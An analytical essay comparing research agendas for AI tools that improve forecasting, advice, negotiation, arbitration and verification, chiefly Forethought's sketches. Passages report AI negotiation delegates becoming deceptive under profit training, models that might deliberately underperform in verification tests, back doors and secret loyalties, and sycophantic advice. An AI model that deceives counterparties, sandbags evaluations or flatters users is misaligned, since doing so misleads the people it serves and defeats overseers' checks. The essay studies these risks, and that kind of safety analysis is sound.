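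The 11-point reduction has a standard error of about 3 points, and the ministry needs a 10-point reduction to break even. With 20,000 runs of each option, the error would shrink to about 0.3 points. But if the game master underestimates how readily governments ban exports, every run contains the same mistake, and more runs won't correct it. The forecast also counts against the reserve, which would save only $17.6 million if the risk is really 12% and it prevents the same share of shortages. Forethought suggests using forecasts to inform the game master's judgements, and a commenter on its announcement proposed merging the two tools.

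Automated open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information, would help people understand current events. For example, when a company says it is closing a factory "for maintenance," an official could click on the statement to see possible explanations and the evidence for each.

One of Forethought's suggested projects would let readers enter their own starting probabilities. Suppose the official thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the closure is routine and not due to contamination. The software finds that inspectors visited twice that month, which it estimates is four times as likely if there was contamination. The odds become 3 to 4, which makes the probability of contamination 57%. A colleague who started at 9 to 1 ends up at 31%. The two can see that they disagree about the starting odds, though the factor of four is only the model's estimate.

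Forethought lists private information and false confidence as the main difficulties with this tool. The most important facts are often the best hidden, and companies that expect this kind of scrutiny may hide more. Forethought's best guess is that better use of public information would still do more good than harm, but it isn't confident.

### Where builders could start

| Tool | Feasibility in early 2026 | A suggested first project |
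|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Basic version possible, reliable version perhaps not | A feed for the builder's own friends |
| Personalised learning | Every part approachable, but hard to make reliable | Software for an organisation's existing courses |
| Deep briefing | Weak on unusual situations and unwritten context | Briefs for a team's own meetings |
| Reflection coach | Something moderately useful shouldn't be hard | Support between sessions with a therapist |
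| Guardian angel | Nothing clearly out of reach, but a major software project | A guard against heated emails |
| Forecasting | Basic version possible, calibration inconsistent | A platform that writes questions and compares forecasters |
| Scenario planning | Basic version easy, results hard to validate | A simulator for a wargame with fixed rules |
| Automated OSINT | Good enough to suggest explanations, not to pick the right one | A browser extension or newsletter |

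AI models have improved a lot since then, so the doubts about reliability have probably aged faster than those about adoption.

Forethought would first aim the personal tools at people who badly want something better, such as those unhappy with their social media habits. Finance, law and healthcare organisations might pay for briefings and guardian angels to avoid expensive mistakes. The strategic tools take more time to use and may need a lot of computing power, so Forethought expects governments and companies to be their main users at first. Someone in each organisation would have to stake their reputation on the tool.

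The people whose decisions matter most may not want these tools. Forethought worries that some leaders in governments and AI companies are too set in their views to try a reflection coach. This is a serious gap in the account of how the tools would do good, because these leaders' blind spots could affect everyone else.

### Better advice from ordinary chatbots

Forethought concedes that dedicated tools may turn out no better than standard chatbots, in which case it suggests that builders try to influence the companies that make the chatbots. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which Tom Davidson wrote and Forethought summarised as *AI for decision advice*, offers draft text for the documents that set out how a company's models should behave.

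Davidson wrote four requests for advice and compared the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the answers he wanted:

- The head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after ambiguous signs that a model is deceptive. Davidson called the chatbots' answers "fairly bad." They analysed the company's strategy in detail but rarely questioned how the boss was making the decision or pointed out likely biases.
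- A senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. A couple of the chatbots mentioned the large benefits of a pandemic bill, but only in passing.
- An OpenAI executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The chatbots gave opinions too readily and didn't ask whether one meeting was a good way to decide.
- A product manager at a bank wants a change of career. The answers were acceptable, but Davidson wanted more questions about why.

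Under the draft, the AI should advise the user rather than decide for them. When the stakes are high, it should ask whether the decision needs more time, information or people. It can raise ethical considerations the user has missed, but must say that they fall outside the question. It should state any disagreement briefly, then help anyway unless the request is harmful. When deciding whether to challenge the user's view of a problem, it should consider whether the user would be grateful, now or in hindsight.

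Davidson spent only a couple of days on this and calls the conclusions very tentative. The comparison shows how the chatbots differed from one person's ideal, but not whether his preferred answers lead to better decisions. The draft also lets the AI act on its own view of what is good for society. Even if it does so openly, one model could nudge millions of people in the same direction.

### Dependence and loss of skill

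People who let AI think for them may become worse at thinking. Forethought calls this "epistemic dependency" and warns that it could make the other risks worse, though it doesn't list it as one of its two biggest concerns.

Experiments support the worry, at least in the short term. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse without it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help weren't significantly faster and understood the code less well, especially if they used the help passively.

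Evidence about experienced professionals is much weaker. In one study, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% afterwards. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients in the two periods differed, and that some related measures didn't decline significantly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) adds that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking don't show that anyone's skills declined.

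A tool's design probably matters a great deal. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept doing than on how often they asked for help. A forecasting tool could therefore ask for the user's own estimate before showing its answer. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes "assisted" offloading, in which the AI supplies reasons that the user works through, from "automated" offloading.

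By this standard, the tutor and the reflection coach look safer than the briefing, since both are supposed to make the user think. The guardian angel is harder to judge, because *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that solves problems before people have put them into words could weaken their curiosity and judgement.

Commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, an experienced scenario planner objected that much of the value of scenario planning comes from getting the relevant people to spend time thinking about the future together. If software takes over, the commenter warned, those people may lose that skill and consider only the options the software lists, and the British civil service might stop training officials in these methods. The commenter didn't consider these problems fatal. Forethought's sketch advises builders to work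 with scenario planners to find out which parts to automate, and its briefing sketch warns against handing decisions over entirely.

### Flattery and private data

A reflection coach can keep its users happy by telling them they are right. Forethought wants to judge such tools by what people think after careful reflection, and Davidson's draft tells the AI to be "honest, not sycophantic." Neither fully protects users. Someone who left a good marriage on a flattering coach's advice may remain grateful for years. The flip tests that Forethought proposed for AI honesty could help. If two partners each describe the same quarrel and the coach sides with both of them, it is probably flattering them.

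The coach would also keep a psychological map of its user, possibly including emotional reactions detected on video. Forethought proposes encrypting the map and storing it locally, which would protect it from outsiders. But the strongest AI models run in data centres, so users may have to choose between better advice and more privacy.

Another risk is that employers misuse these tools. A company that installs guardian angels to prevent bad trades could also learn from them which employees are exhausted or angry. Forethought calls tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels." A fallen angel that discouraged employees from sending emails criticising management would need almost the same software as a guardian angel.

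### Advantages for the powerful

Forethought thinks the strategic tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. But it expects governments and companies to get them first, and warns that if more computing power keeps improving foresight, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else, then spend their gains on even better tools. Forethought's best guess is that developing the tools is still good overall, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting. The public would benefit mainly through search engines, journalists and other intermediaries, so how much it benefits depends largely on whether those intermediaries can afford good tools.

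Forethought gives two examples of misuse: selfish scheming and a growing advantage for the rich. The war in Iran has provided a military example. FlightGlobal reported that in late February 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision posted satellite images of two American aircraft carriers and the planes on one of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a growing market of Chinese firms, some with links to the military, that combine AI with public data to track American forces. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* reported that American defence intelligence concluded in April that Iran was using MizarVision's images to choose targets. The company's software labels equipment automatically, which cuts the work from hours to minutes.

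Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the US government has asked satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East. This may protect troops, but satellite images are only one source of information. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) found detailed and potentially sensitive information about American bases on public mapping sites.

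Restrictions also make it harder for the public to check official accounts of the war or expose fakes. The German broadcaster DW reports that people now use AI to add convincing damage to real satellite pictures, and that the shortage of genuine images makes the problem worse. An automated OSINT tool could report these fakes as evidence. Governments with their own spy satellites can still make these checks, so the restrictions widen the gap between states and the public that Forethought hoped automated OSINT would narrow.

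## Forethought's sketches of tools for negotiation, arbitration and verification

Better information won't stop AI companies from racing if none of them trusts the others to keep a deal. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar took up this problem in a Forethought article on "defense-favoured coordination tech," published on 5 April 2026. They sketch six tools, for group decisions, bargaining, disputes, introductions, public oversight and checking promises.

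Forethought's February overview listed facilitation, negotiation and a matchmaking service called "Magic network" under coordination, and arbitration, monitoring and democratic transparency under "assurance and privacy." The April article puts all six together and gives the matchmaking service the plainer name "background networking." Forethought also merged the two groups in a later copy of the overview. The bigger change is that the article's introduction includes a warning about misuse, which the overview lacked.

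### Decisions, introductions and disputes

Fast facilitation software would replace some meetings. Suppose 60 members of a housing cooperative have to decide whether to replace the boiler. The software talks to each member privately, maps the arguments, and goes back to anyone who may know something that could affect the decision. It then circulates a proposal and revises it until most people can accept it. Forethought considers this fairly feasible for groups of 3 to 300. Private conversations help shy members speak up, but they let a dishonest member make claims that nobody else hears. Forethought suggests keeping the process open enough for people to check for such abuse.

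Background networking would introduce people who could help each other. The software would use emails, social media and chatbot histories to build a private profile of what each user wants, then search for matches and reveal just enough for both sides to decide whether to talk. Companies and governments could exploit this data if too many people can see it, but criminals could find partners unobserved if nobody can. Forethought says it doesn't know how best to handle this trade-off.

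Cheap arbitration would make small contracts safer. Imagine that a florist hires a designer to build a $3,000 website:

1. Before they sign, the software reads the contract and both sides confirm its interpretation. It flags "ready by spring" as vague, and they agree on 1 April.
2. The florist puts the money in escrow, an account that neither side controls alone.
3. The designer finishes on 20 April and blames the florist for sending photographs late. The software collects the emails and interviews both of them.
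4. It considers the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent and ordinary morality, and simulates a debate between them. It awards the designer $2,700 and explains why.
5. The escrow service pays out. Either side can pay a small fee for a second automated review or a larger one for a human review, and can ultimately go to court.

Forethought thinks existing models could do basic versions of most of these tasks but might lack the judgement for high-stakes cases. Software can use emails to establish when photographs arrived, but it has much more trouble with two conflicting accounts of what a builder did in someone's kitchen. Nobody can yet verify that an AI arbitrator is neutral. A reader pointed out that tools built on the same model would share its blind spots, so a second automated review might repeat the first one's mistake. Forethought suggests running the software alongside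 ordinary arbitration for a while, without letting its verdicts count.

### Bargaining through a mediator

In automated negotiation, an AI delegate represents each person or organisation. The delegate reads background documents and asks its user about important uncertainties. Forethought also suggests building delegates that learn people's preferences from interviews or online history, for use in several of the other tools. A user could have different delegates for different jobs.

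A trusted third party runs a neutral mediator between the delegates. Both sides can give the mediator private information, which it uses to look for a deal but does not pass on. Suppose one café is selling a used espresso machine to another. The seller would accept anything above $600, and the buyer would pay up to $810. The mediator receives both figures and proposes $705. Each delegate takes the offer back to its user and explains why a better one would be hard to get.

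If the mediator always splits the difference, however, the buyer has a reason to lie. By claiming a limit of $640, the buyer gets the machine for $620 and saves $85. The seller has the same reason to exaggerate, and if both do it, the mediator may find no price within both stated limits.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that better rules can't fully solve this problem. They consider one buyer, one seller and one object. Each knows only what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its own range. If the ranges overlap, no set of rules can meet all four of these conditions:

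- Each side does best by being honest, provided the other side is honest too.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The sale goes ahead whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- No outsider puts in money.

The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why. To make honesty the buyer's best choice, the rules have to give the buyer the entire gain from the trade. The same is true of the seller, so the two together would have to receive twice the gain that the trade produces.

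Suppose each café thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,200. Both name a price at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, they use these formulas:

asking price = ⅔ × value to the seller + $300

bid = ⅔ × value to the buyer + $100

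A seller who values a machine at $600 asks for $700. A buyer who values it at $1,050 bids $800, and they trade at $750. But a buyer who values it at $810 bids only $640, so there is no sale, although any price between $600 and $810 would have left both better off. They trade only if the buyer values the machine at least $300 more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rules would produce a larger average gain in this case without a subsidy.

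| Rule | Worthwhile sales completed | Average gain per pair of cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale, with an outside subsidy | 100% | $200 |
| Best rules without a subsidy | 56% | $169 |
| Fixed price of $600, take it or leave it | 50% | $150 |
| Rules that maximise a broker's profit | 25% | $100, including the broker's share |

The subsidy would have to average at least $200 per pair, which is the whole gain from trade. The best rules lose nearly half the worthwhile sales but only about 16% of the gain, because the lost sales are the least valuable. A fixed price does almost as well, and under it nobody can gain by lying about their limit. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that private information reduces the possible gain by at most half when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

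It matters who runs the mediator because, given the broker's result, a company that controlled the only route to a deal would make the most money by blocking three-quarters of the worthwhile sales.

Forethought concludes that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit the liar unless people give up many good deals, and hopes to make this rare. A reader replied that designers might as well reward honesty and accept losing those deals. In the café example, the mediator could ask for the true values, approve a sale only if they are at least $300 apart, and set the price at $200 plus a third of their sum. Honesty would then be each side's best choice, and the results would be the same as before. But the mediator would have to refuse the sale when the values are $600 and $810, even though it knew that both cafés would benefit. If its operator ever allowed such sales, users would learn to lie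 again.

One of Forethought's authors answered that the theorem assumes perfectly rational bargainers, whereas real people may be unable to work out the best lie. Better delegates would weaken that defence, because they could work it out. Another author pointed to reputation, repeated dealings, and bringing in more parties and more issues. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* supports the point about more parties, citing a long line of work showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But a treaty between two governments, or a pact among a few AI companies, has very few parties.

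### Will the delegates be honest?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models in which only the buyer knew the demand for a product. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain before allowing for delay. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gain.

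Training may make delegates less honest. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When only one side knew both price limits, it usually misled the other without telling outright lies, but it gained nothing from this and typically got less than half the surplus. Models trained to make more money got better deals and became more dishonest. Training both sides together reduced the total gain. Forethought wants delegates to learn to get good results for their users, so these findings are a direct warning about its design. The price ranges in the experiment never overlapped, so the impossibility theorem didn't apply and the high rate of agreement doesn't contradict it.

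A commenter on Forethought's article worried about the reverse problem, in which honest delegates lose out to humans who exaggerate or break their word. An author replied that a delegate could withhold information without lying, and could build a reputation for honesty that few individuals make enough deals to earn. Reputation should work in a marketplace where the same delegate makes thousands of deals, but it is less helpful for a one-off treaty.

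The choice of delegate can also leave both sides worse off. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives an invented example in which two parties each save money by using a cheap model, and the second also adds a pricing tool that strengthens its position. Each ends up with a payoff of 3.90, but with better models and no tool, the first would have had 3.91 and the second 4.23. A platform could raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47 by banning the tool, but the second party's payoff would fall to 3.85, so it would have a reason to object.

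### Checking a promise without seeing the data

Confidential monitoring would let one organisation prove something to another without handing over its secrets. Suppose AI companies A and B agree to postpone any training run above a certain size, and B wants to know whether A is complying:

1. **Questions.** A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on exactly what it should find out, such as whether A has started a run above the limit since 1 March.
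2. **Data access.** The auditor examines A's computing logs, purchases and internal messages, and requests anything important that seems to be missing.
3. **Report.** Both companies receive its answers, along with its assessment of whether it had enough access and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
4. **Deletion.** The operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It suggests starting with lower-stakes uses, such as showing that a clothing company sourced its products ethically without naming its suppliers.

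The data is the weakest point. A could run the forbidden project on computers hidden from the auditor, or fill its files with documents faked by a language model. When a commenter raised the problem of fakes, one of the authors replied that the auditor would eventually have to explore for itself, perhaps using robots with cameras, because a whole fake world is much harder to build than a fake document. The commenter objected that cameras can't settle whether an action counts as evading an agreement. The author agreed that settling such questions was not the main use.

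A also has to trust the auditor with its secrets. One approach is to run the auditor in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program even from the computer's owner and certifies which program it loaded. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor of this kind that answers true-or-false questions about private data and signs the results. In one version, some of the data still goes to an outside AI company. Even true-or-false answers can reveal a lot, since 20 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one number out of a million, so A would be wise to limit the questions in advance.

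The hardware is not fully trustworthy either. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, says users must still trust the chip maker and whoever houses the machine. The certificate proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed two attacks in 2025 that let someone with physical access to such a machine extract its secrets. A full fix requires new hardware. Guarded data centres offer some protection, but A and B must agree on whose guards to trust.

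*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors need enough access to an AI model to be sure they are testing the right one, and that this access creates security risks. A model might also deliberately do badly in the tests, which may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced AI. A British government pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, reported in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), provides some groundwork for such inspections.

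### Oversight of institutions and their rules

Structured transparency for democratic oversight would use similar technology to hold public institutions to account, including ones that might prefer secrecy. Forethought's example is Britain's Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of its faulty Horizon computer system. AI could compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and flag contradictions. In the simple version, an existing watchdog uses this software to process more documents, and people review the serious cases. In the ambitious version, institutions continuously deposit their records in a secure system that no human can browse, and the public sees summaries of the system's findings.

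Forethought considered the basic software already feasible, but laws might have to change before watchdogs could collect much more data. An institution could also falsify its records, and a false alarm could defame an innocent official. Forethought would let officials respond with further evidence. Builders could first test the software on public documents from old cases, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

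"Charter tech" would examine governing rules for ways to abuse them. If a club submitted a draft constitution, for example, the software might warn that a chair who sets the agenda can prevent any vote on replacing the chair, then suggest a safer rule. A would-be autocrat could use the same analysis to find weaknesses in a country's constitution, so Forethought wants many people to have access to the software.

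### The same tools for cartels and coups

A confidential auditor would strengthen a cartel in the same way that it would strengthen a pact between AI companies. Suppose two cement companies secretly agree to charge $120 a ton instead of $100. Each would gain by quietly selling at $115, and no court will enforce their agreement, so the cartel may well collapse. An auditor that could read both companies' invoices and report only whether either had broken the agreement would make the cartel more likely to last. It could also help coup plotters and criminal gangs, who struggle to trust each other. Forethought also fears that people will become more selfish if automated agreements replace the social ties that now encourage them to behave well.

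Forethought gives three reasons to go ahead despite these dangers. The first is that the benefits could be large. It thinks society may need some of these tools to get through the development of advanced AI safely, and could use them to organise against cartels and plotters. This is a serious argument, but the bad uses could still come before the good ones. Forethought itself expects businesses to adopt the tools before diplomats do.

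Forethought also argues that the tools are close to inevitable, so careful people should get involved early to influence which versions exist and who has them. The argument is convincing for negotiation and arbitration, which companies will pay for. It is much weaker for confidential monitoring, because Forethought doubts that commercial incentives alone will produce it and proposes philanthropic and government funding. If a dangerous tool might not arrive for years without a donor's help, the donor can't dismiss the danger on the grounds that the tool was inevitable.

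The third reply is that some versions are much safer than others. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in open facilitation or widely available charter tech. This reply is the most persuasive of the three, though these two kinds of tools do little to help rivals verify each other's promises.

Commenters also warned that if the same few models negotiate, arbitrate and audit for everyone, a misaligned or hacked model could influence a huge number of agreements. One author was more worried about hacking than misalignment in the near term, and suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the new ones and investigating any disagreements. This would help unless the older models had the same fault.

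### Choosing projects

Forethought uses "defense-favoured" loosely, to describe thoughtful projects that take possible harms seriously and aim at carefully chosen kinds of tool. It says it isn't yet confident which kinds are best. Funders can't use this description to screen projects, since nearly every applicant will consider their own project thoughtful.

A LessWrong post, *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026), offers a more precise rule for another dual-use technology, lie detection. Reliable lie detectors could strengthen treaties, but they could also help dictators purge disloyal officials. The post argues that the balance depends largely on how much willing participation a detector needs from its subject, and that it is better to speed up detectors that need extremely little. Whether or not the argument is right, a funder can ask how much participation a detector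 would need before funding it.

Funders could similarly ask whether outsiders can tell that an agreement exists and what it covers, and whether a coordination tool mainly helps people who could already use courts and auditors or people who couldn't. Arbitration that depends on the courts looks fairly safe, because a judge can refuse to enforce a price-fixing deal. If the same software paid out through cryptocurrency, it would work just as well for smugglers. A confidential auditor could accept only agreements that the parties had made public, which would work for an AI treaty but not for a cartel. That rule would also exclude some legitimate users, such as companies discussing a merger or governments that need to test a treaty privately before announcing it.

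## How the agendas differ in priorities and theories of change

If a donor wanted to fund one tool, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) would probably suggest a public consultation, Finnveden a forecasting benchmark, and Forethought a test of how AI models behave. In the table, "first" marks the kind of tool each group has favoured most. Only Forethought has published a full ranking, so for the others this is a judgement based on what they built or wrote about most.

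| Kind of tool | Ought | AI Objectives Institute | CIP | Finnveden, 2024 | Forethought, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Partly: supporting quotations in Elicit | Yes: Lucid Lens | Partly: citing evidence during deliberation | Yes | Yes |
| Track records | No | No | No | Partly: for AI systems and institutions | Yes |
| Tests of AI honesty | No | Partly: research on deceptive behaviour | Partly: tests of political bias | Yes | First, within "AI character" |
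| Forecasting | Partly: as an intended use | Partly: a project with Metaculus | Partly: prediction markets | First | Yes |
| Personal advice | First: a research assistant | Yes: Moral Mirror | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberation | No | First | First | No | Yes |
| Negotiation | No | Partly: finding options that benefit both sides | No | No | Yes |
| Verification | No | No | No | Partly: checking how developers trained a model | Yes |
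| AI for philosophy | No | No | No | Yes | Second, within "macrostrategy" |

Some entries fit the table only loosely, such as Elicit, which helps people with research papers rather than their personal lives. Finnveden's two favourites in January 2024 have no row because they aren't tools: laws against AI persuasion, and an organisation that does research with AI. Forecasting is listed as his "first" because it features in four of his six favourite technical projects in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*. He says there that he wrote mostly about technical work because of how the post came about, and that he considers it just as important to get people to trust AI the right amount.

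Finnveden's column looks a lot like Forethought's, but he is a Forethought affiliate and co-wrote one of its main articles. Their agreement on a tool is therefore weaker evidence for it than agreement between either of them and CIP.

### Eight projects in order

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* for Forethought in March 2026. They list eight projects, roughly in order of how excited they are about each:

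1. AI character evaluation. An independent organisation would test AI models for honesty, concern for others and sensible refusals, and compare the results with what developers say their models should do.
2. Automated macrostrategy. Researchers would prepare AI to do macrostrategy, which is big-picture thinking about where civilisation is heading and what to do about it.
3. AI security assessment. Auditors would look for sabotage, back doors and secret loyalties in AI models.
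4. Deals with AI systems. A broker would offer misaligned models a credible reward for admitting it and helping to fix the problem.
5. Tools for collective epistemics, such as the reliability tracker.
6. Tools for coordination, such as negotiation software and confidential monitoring.
7. A space governance institute. A think tank would study matters such as data centres in orbit and who may claim resources beyond Earth.
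8. A coalition of machine-learning scientists. Members would agree to act together if AI developers crossed certain red lines, for example by refusing to work for them. Their leverage will mostly disappear once AI can do their jobs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think useful AI macrostrategy could arrive three to six months sooner if people collected examples of good reasoning, reserved future computing power, and were willing to spend well over $100 million on running the models. They point to an existing dataset in which thoughtful people rated conceptual arguments, but estimate that training would need dozens of times more ratings.

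Fifth and sixth place are at most a partial retreat from the call a year earlier for about 30% of the existential-risk field to work on useful AI applications. Tools for the general public and for negotiators slipped. But the epistemic tools in Forethought's 2025 paper also included AI for philosophy and systems that evaluate how truthful other systems are, and close relatives of both now hold the top two places.

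A project's rank is also different from the share of the workforce it should get. Both recommendations could be right if, for example, character evaluation needed only 20 people and tools for epistemics and coordination could occupy several hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how many people each project needs. They say that, of the eight projects, Forethought is working on character evaluation and space governance and is very interested in macrostrategy. Forethought has published designs for the tools ranked fifth and sixth, but is mainly encouraging other people to build them.

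MacAskill and Moorhouse favour tools that change incentives over tools that help individual users, yet the first tool they describe is an AI "chief of staff" that manages one person's life and appeals to that person's better nature. They expect such assistants to be widespread within a year or two, and a popular one could influence a lot of behaviour. But it would do so by advising each user, without giving anyone a stronger incentive to be honest.

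### Four theories of change

The agendas rely on four main chains of steps:

- **Better decisions by a few key actors:** AI produces better forecasts and analysis → leaders of AI companies and governments consult it before decisions they can't reverse → they accept findings they dislike → they change course.
- **Changed incentives for public speakers:** software checks public statements cheaply → many people see the results → those who mislead lose votes, readers or customers → they mislead less → society notices dangers sooner.
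- **Better AI models through measurement:** testers publish scores for honesty and judgement → developers want higher scores → they train models that really are more honest → users get better answers without having to install anything.
- **Wider public power over AI:** consultations ask people what they want from AI → software summarises the answers faithfully → a body with authority has to act on them → developers build different systems.

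Finnveden's theory of change relies most on a few key actors, as does Forethought's in its work on forecasting, personal advice and macrostrategy. Ought also hoped that AI would improve policy decisions. The weakest step in this approach is getting leaders to act on advice that requires them to give something up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest asking decision-makers for "soft commitments" to draw on AI's strategic advice where appropriate. Such a commitment might get a leader to read the advice, but it is unlikely to hold if the advice is to give up a lead worth billions of dollars.

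Forethought's sketches for checking claims and sources depend on changing public speakers' incentives, which Finnveden's proposed persuasion laws would also do. This approach is most likely to fail with the audience, who may see that a politician lied and vote for that politician anyway. Forethought also looks ahead to AI systems doing much of people's reading for them. An assistant could discount a known liar's claims every time, even if its user had forgotten the lie. But whoever trained the assistant would then hold some of the power to punish liars.

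Measurement has the widest support. Forethought's top-ranked project, Finnveden's benchmarks and CIP's Weval all rely on it, and *Truthful AI* proposed certifiers in 2021. Ought also wanted better models, but hoped to get them by supervising how a model reasons. Measurement is weakest in assuming that a high score means an honest model, because developers can train to the test. MacAskill and Moorhouse would make that harder to do by testing models in long conversations with real people and in groups of interacting AIs. They would also hold each developer to its own published rules. A developer could respond by publishing weaker rules, so the testers would need to review the rules as well.

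CIP and the AI Objectives Institute put most of their effort into giving the public more power. Some of Forethought's coordination tools also serve this goal, especially the one that compares an institution's public statements with its records. This approach is weakest where it depends on a body with authority to act, because CIP's partners have so far been free to ignore what the public told them.

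The AI Objectives Institute's theory of change has a second gap, between improving public deliberation and aligning advanced AI. The institute argues that existential risk persists because societies fail to coordinate, so better public deliberation should reduce the risk. It also expects a "natural continuity" between socially useful AI today and the long-term alignment of AI with human flourishing, though it admits the relationship may be complex and unexpected. A town that uses Talk to the City to plan its library hours gets practice in consulting people, but it is much less clear how that practice would help anyone control a far more powerful AI system.

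### Adoption, markets and time

The agendas need cooperation from very different numbers of people. CIP can run a consultation with one willing institution and about a thousand paid participants. Finnveden mainly needs to persuade a handful of AI companies and governments, which have strong reasons to refuse. Forethought's claim-checkers, which would put a context note on every web page, need either millions of readers, many of whom don't much care, or a few platforms that already have those readers.

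The agendas also disagree about markets. Finnveden and Forethought mostly work around them by looking for tools that companies will neglect or build too late. The AI Objectives Institute likes differential development partly because it can make progress without directly opposing existing incentives. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project thought the usual way of funding new technology was part of the problem. It considered the venture-backed startup model well suited to fast-growing businesses with few physical assets and little accountability, but dangerous for building things that whole societies depend on. It and the AI Objectives Institute were designing a company with capped returns as an alternative.

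If CIP is right, Forethought's advice to start with paying customers could keep a tool from reaching the public. A reliability tracker first sold to traders, for example, may attract investors who would rather keep it a product for traders. Forethought could reply that a tool with no income may not last long enough to reach the public either.

Finnveden wrote his January 2024 lists mainly for a world in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, according to Forethought's introduction to the series. MacAskill and Moorhouse care about differences of three to six months. Evans and colleagues suggested when announcing *Truthful AI* in 2021 that there might be a window of opportunity to set standards for how language models behave. The AI Objectives Institute saw less urgency, because it thought that earlier work might have more impact but that differential development never stops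 being useful.

CIP hoped in 2023 to see several of its new institutions running within 18 months, but it didn't tie its plans to a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The timing matters because public institutions are slow. If the most important decisions come in the next two years, a forecasting team that already works for an AI company can influence them, but a citizens' council that needs a new law probably can't. If those decisions are 15 years away, the council has time to build authority, and most of today's forecasting software will be obsolete.

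### Where the agendas conflict

The sharpest conflict is between giving AI companies better advice and giving the public more power over them. Finnveden wants forecasting teams inside the companies, which would make the people who set the course of AI more capable. CIP's white paper objects that a few people with a narrow set of assumptions usually set the early course of a powerful technology.

Suppose a citizens' jury must approve each new AI model. A company's forecasters predict that the jury will probably approve the company's next model in March but reject it in June, after a critical study comes out, so the company applies in February. The forecasts are accurate and the company breaks no rule, but it uses the forecasts to get around the jury.

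Finnveden recognises part of this problem. He thinks it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. He also hopes early demonstrations will alert outsiders to the advantage AI companies are about to gain and lead them to demand more transparency. Both ideas would help, but an opposition party with a good forecaster is still a small group of insiders. Finnveden also expects the companies to have privileged access to the best models, so equal access would depend on the companies granting it voluntarily or on a law requiring it.

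CIP and Forethought also look for different qualities in an answer. The consensus score in Polis rewards statements that every opinion group accepts. MacAskill and Moorhouse want benchmarks that separate good reasoning from agreeableness and avoidance of taboo conclusions, and they suggest collecting examples from people such as graduate students in philosophy. An argument that some AI systems deserve legal rights might impress those students but get almost no support in Polis. Letting the public choose the goals and having AI work out how to reach them would not resolve this conflict, because whether AI systems deserve rights is itself a question about goals, and both groups would claim it.

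Forethought sees it as an advantage that a single team can speed up a useful tool without getting anyone's agreement. CIP would probably see this as the usual problem of a few people deciding for everyone which technology comes first. That objection is weak when the tool is a fact-checker that readers can switch off, but much stronger when it is software that could lock humanity into a bad choice.

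Finnveden would like groups with different politics to train their own truth-seeking AIs, or to check a shared one. If the separate AIs tended to reach the same conclusions, each side would have a reason to believe them. A commenter on Evans and colleagues' proposals feared that several rival judges of truth would divide the internet into camps, each with its own censorship and propaganda, but thought this was probably better than having a single judge. Who is right depends on whether the AIs converge, and there is little reason to expect that on disputed moral questions.

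### Needs that few lists cover

Claim checking and forecasting have an entry in every column of the table. Track records, negotiation and verification each have a plain "yes" only from Forethought. Only Finnveden and Forethought support AI for philosophy, so that work depends on one small circle of people.

The three tools with a single "yes" all help people make agreements or check whether others keep their commitments. AI companies that race because they distrust one another need this kind of help, and more forecasts won't meet that need. Weak commercial demand partly explains the gap for confidential monitoring, as Forethought recognises, but it doesn't explain the gap for negotiation.

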